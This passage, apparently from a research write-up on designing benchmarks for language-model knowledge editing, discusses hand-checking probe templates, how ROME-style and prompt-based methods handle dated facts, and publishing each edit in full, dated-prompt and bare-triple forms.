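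The two sets of results suggest checking any automatic wording by hand. If each sentence has a 93 per cent chance of keeping its meaning, independently of the others, a record with ten probes has only a 48 per cent chance of being entirely right. Templates reduce the work, because one person can check "Who was the [office] of [country] on [date]?" once and use it for every country. Chia finds that most qualifiers go with only a few relations, so the number of templates should be manageable. But a bad template spoils every record that uses it.

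### Methods that accept only a short prompt

An editing method that works through the prompt can include the full text of an edit. One type of example in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the new fact, and it could include a date or a degree without any change to the method.

ROME and similar methods need a named subject and a short sentence that stops just before the answer. The sentence can still start with a date, as in "On 1 September 2026, the head of government of the United Kingdom was", but the date barely affects the signal these methods rely on.

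An experiment by Huang and colleagues suggests that this is less of an obstacle than it seems. They inserted PRISM Edit's single replacement signal for the subject's name directly into a model that their method had already edited. The model then answered correctly for the current date, the earlier date and no date in 98 of 100 records. A signal calculated from the new answer alone almost always failed on earlier dates, so the edit also needs the old answer as a target.

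They tested only one current and one earlier answer for each subject, so adding Truss as a third would go beyond their tests. They expect the approach to extend to other kinds of context, but haven't tried roles or places.

Some methods may still accept only a bare triple, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Keir Starmer → Andy Burnham). A benchmark can include them if it publishes each edit in three forms (the full text, a short dated prompt and the bare triple) and reports which one each method received. If a method given the bare triple scores poorly on questions about the past, that is partly because the triple has no dates. Two methods can be compared fairly only if both received the same form.

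A drawback of longer text is that a model trained on an edited passage often recalls a fact only when the preceding text is also in the prompt, according to *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026). The effect was strongest for facts late in the passage, where a date or a degree often appears. The probes should therefore omit the edit text for any method that changes the weights, and the builder should vary the order of the details. Otherwise a model might seem to have missed Burnham's start date when it had learned the date but could produce it only after the rest of the sentence.
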